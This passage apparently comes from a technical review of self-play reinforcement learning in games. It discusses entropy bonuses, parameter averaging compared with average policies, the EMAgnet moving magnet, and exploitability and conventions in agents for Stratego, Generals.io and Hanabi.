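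The entropy bonus mattered more than the choice between current and past opponents. Without the bonus, the agent trained by current-policy self-play won 37.1% of games against the strongest scripted player, 6.4 points less than with the best bonus setting. A larger bonus also did worse than the best setting, winning 39.7%. Comparing sampling rules at one poorly chosen entropy setting may therefore be misleading.

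### Why a parameter average is not an average policy

Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent do keep a trace of their past. Both deploy a running average of the network's parameters instead of the latest ones. Straka and colleagues update it after each iteration by

$$\bar\theta_t = 0.999\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + 0.001\,\theta_t$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the current parameters. Older parameters gradually lose their influence, and those from 1,000 iterations ago count about 37% as much as the newest.

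Averaging the parameters of checkpoints takes almost no compute, but it does not produce the average policy of fictitious play. Suppose a player in matching pennies chooses heads with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. One checkpoint has $\theta = 0$ and chooses heads half the time, and another has $\theta = 6$ and chooses heads 99.8% of the time. The average policy draws one of them at random before each game, so it chooses heads 75% of the time. A policy with the average parameter, $\theta = 3$, chooses heads 95% of the time.

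The two can differ far more in a large network, because a small change in parameters may alter behaviour in complicated ways. Parameter averaging also does not account for how often each old policy would reach a given decision, as the correct average must. Robinson's theorem therefore offers no guarantee for the result.

Averaging the network's parameters over training seems to help in practice. In three long Generals.io runs, Straka and colleagues regularly played the averaged network against the latest one. The averaged network was weaker at first, while it still included many parameters from early, unskilled versions. From iteration 4,000 on, it was ahead in every test, by an average of 65 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. By iteration 39,000, its lead had shrunk to 32 points. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out abrupt changes and may retain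 replies to strategies the newest policy no longer meets. In Stratego, Sokota and colleagues found that the averaged network was at least as strong as the latest one and varied less between runs.

The average can also guide training. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the magnet in PPO, because a uniform magnet pulls the policy towards every action, including useless ones. To show this, the paper adds a "forfeit" action to three small games, which always scores lower than the worst ordinary result. In rock-paper-scissors with forfeits, a uniform magnet keeps pulling the policy towards forfeiting a quarter of its games. A magnet made from the policy's own recent parameters stops pulling it towards forfeits soon after the policy stops choosing them.

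The two kinds of magnet were compared in nine games, with 24 seeds each. They did about equally well in rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, but the moving magnet produced lower exploitability once the forfeit action was available.

The difference was greatest when players had to walk across a grid to select each action and forfeited if they failed to arrive in time. In rock-paper-scissors, training with the moving magnet reached low exploitability within 2 million steps. With a uniform magnet whose strength fell steadily to zero, training made no progress for about 7 million steps. When the uniform magnet's strength followed a different schedule, exploitability stayed high throughout.

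Maidment and colleagues describe the moving magnet as accumulating a smoothed mixture of the strategies encountered as the policy cycles. This is similar to the purpose of a pool of past policies, although the learner never plays against the mixture. They did not compare the moving magnet with a method that uses past opponents.

### Unseen weaknesses and unfamiliar partners

Defenders of stored opponents can reply that an agent that beats people may still be exploitable, as the attacks on KataGo showed. Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent were evaluated against human players, other programs and checkpoints from the same projects. Niemeijer's weeks of preparation and the 256 games against one Generals.io expert make an obvious flaw unlikely, but people search for flaws far less thoroughly than an opponent trained for millions of games.

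Policy-gradient agents can also remain quite exploitable while beating their rivals. Rudolph and colleagues estimated the exploitability of their version of magnetic mirror descent at about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex, both played on a nine-cell board. Nobody can compute the same figure for Stratego, and it could be higher.

This objection also applies to stored opponents. AlphaStar's online matches didn't settle the same question, and the methods with pools usually did worse in the exploitability tests. The case for a pool is stronger in games that require cooperation, because exploitability doesn't measure how well an agent copes with a new partner.

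Ataraxos's training method has worked outside two-player zero-sum games. Sokota and colleagues used it to set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and to beat the best existing programs at dou dizhu, in which two players team up against a third. But all the players in Hanabi were copies of the same system, as were the two teammates in dou dizhu, so these tests measure how well agents cooperate when they have learned the same conventions.

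Regularisation alone may not give separate training runs the same conventions. In the lever game, a strong entropy bonus keeps an agent from settling on a lever too soon. But as the bonus shrinks to zero, each run settles on one of the nine identical levers by chance, so agents from separate runs will usually choose different ones.
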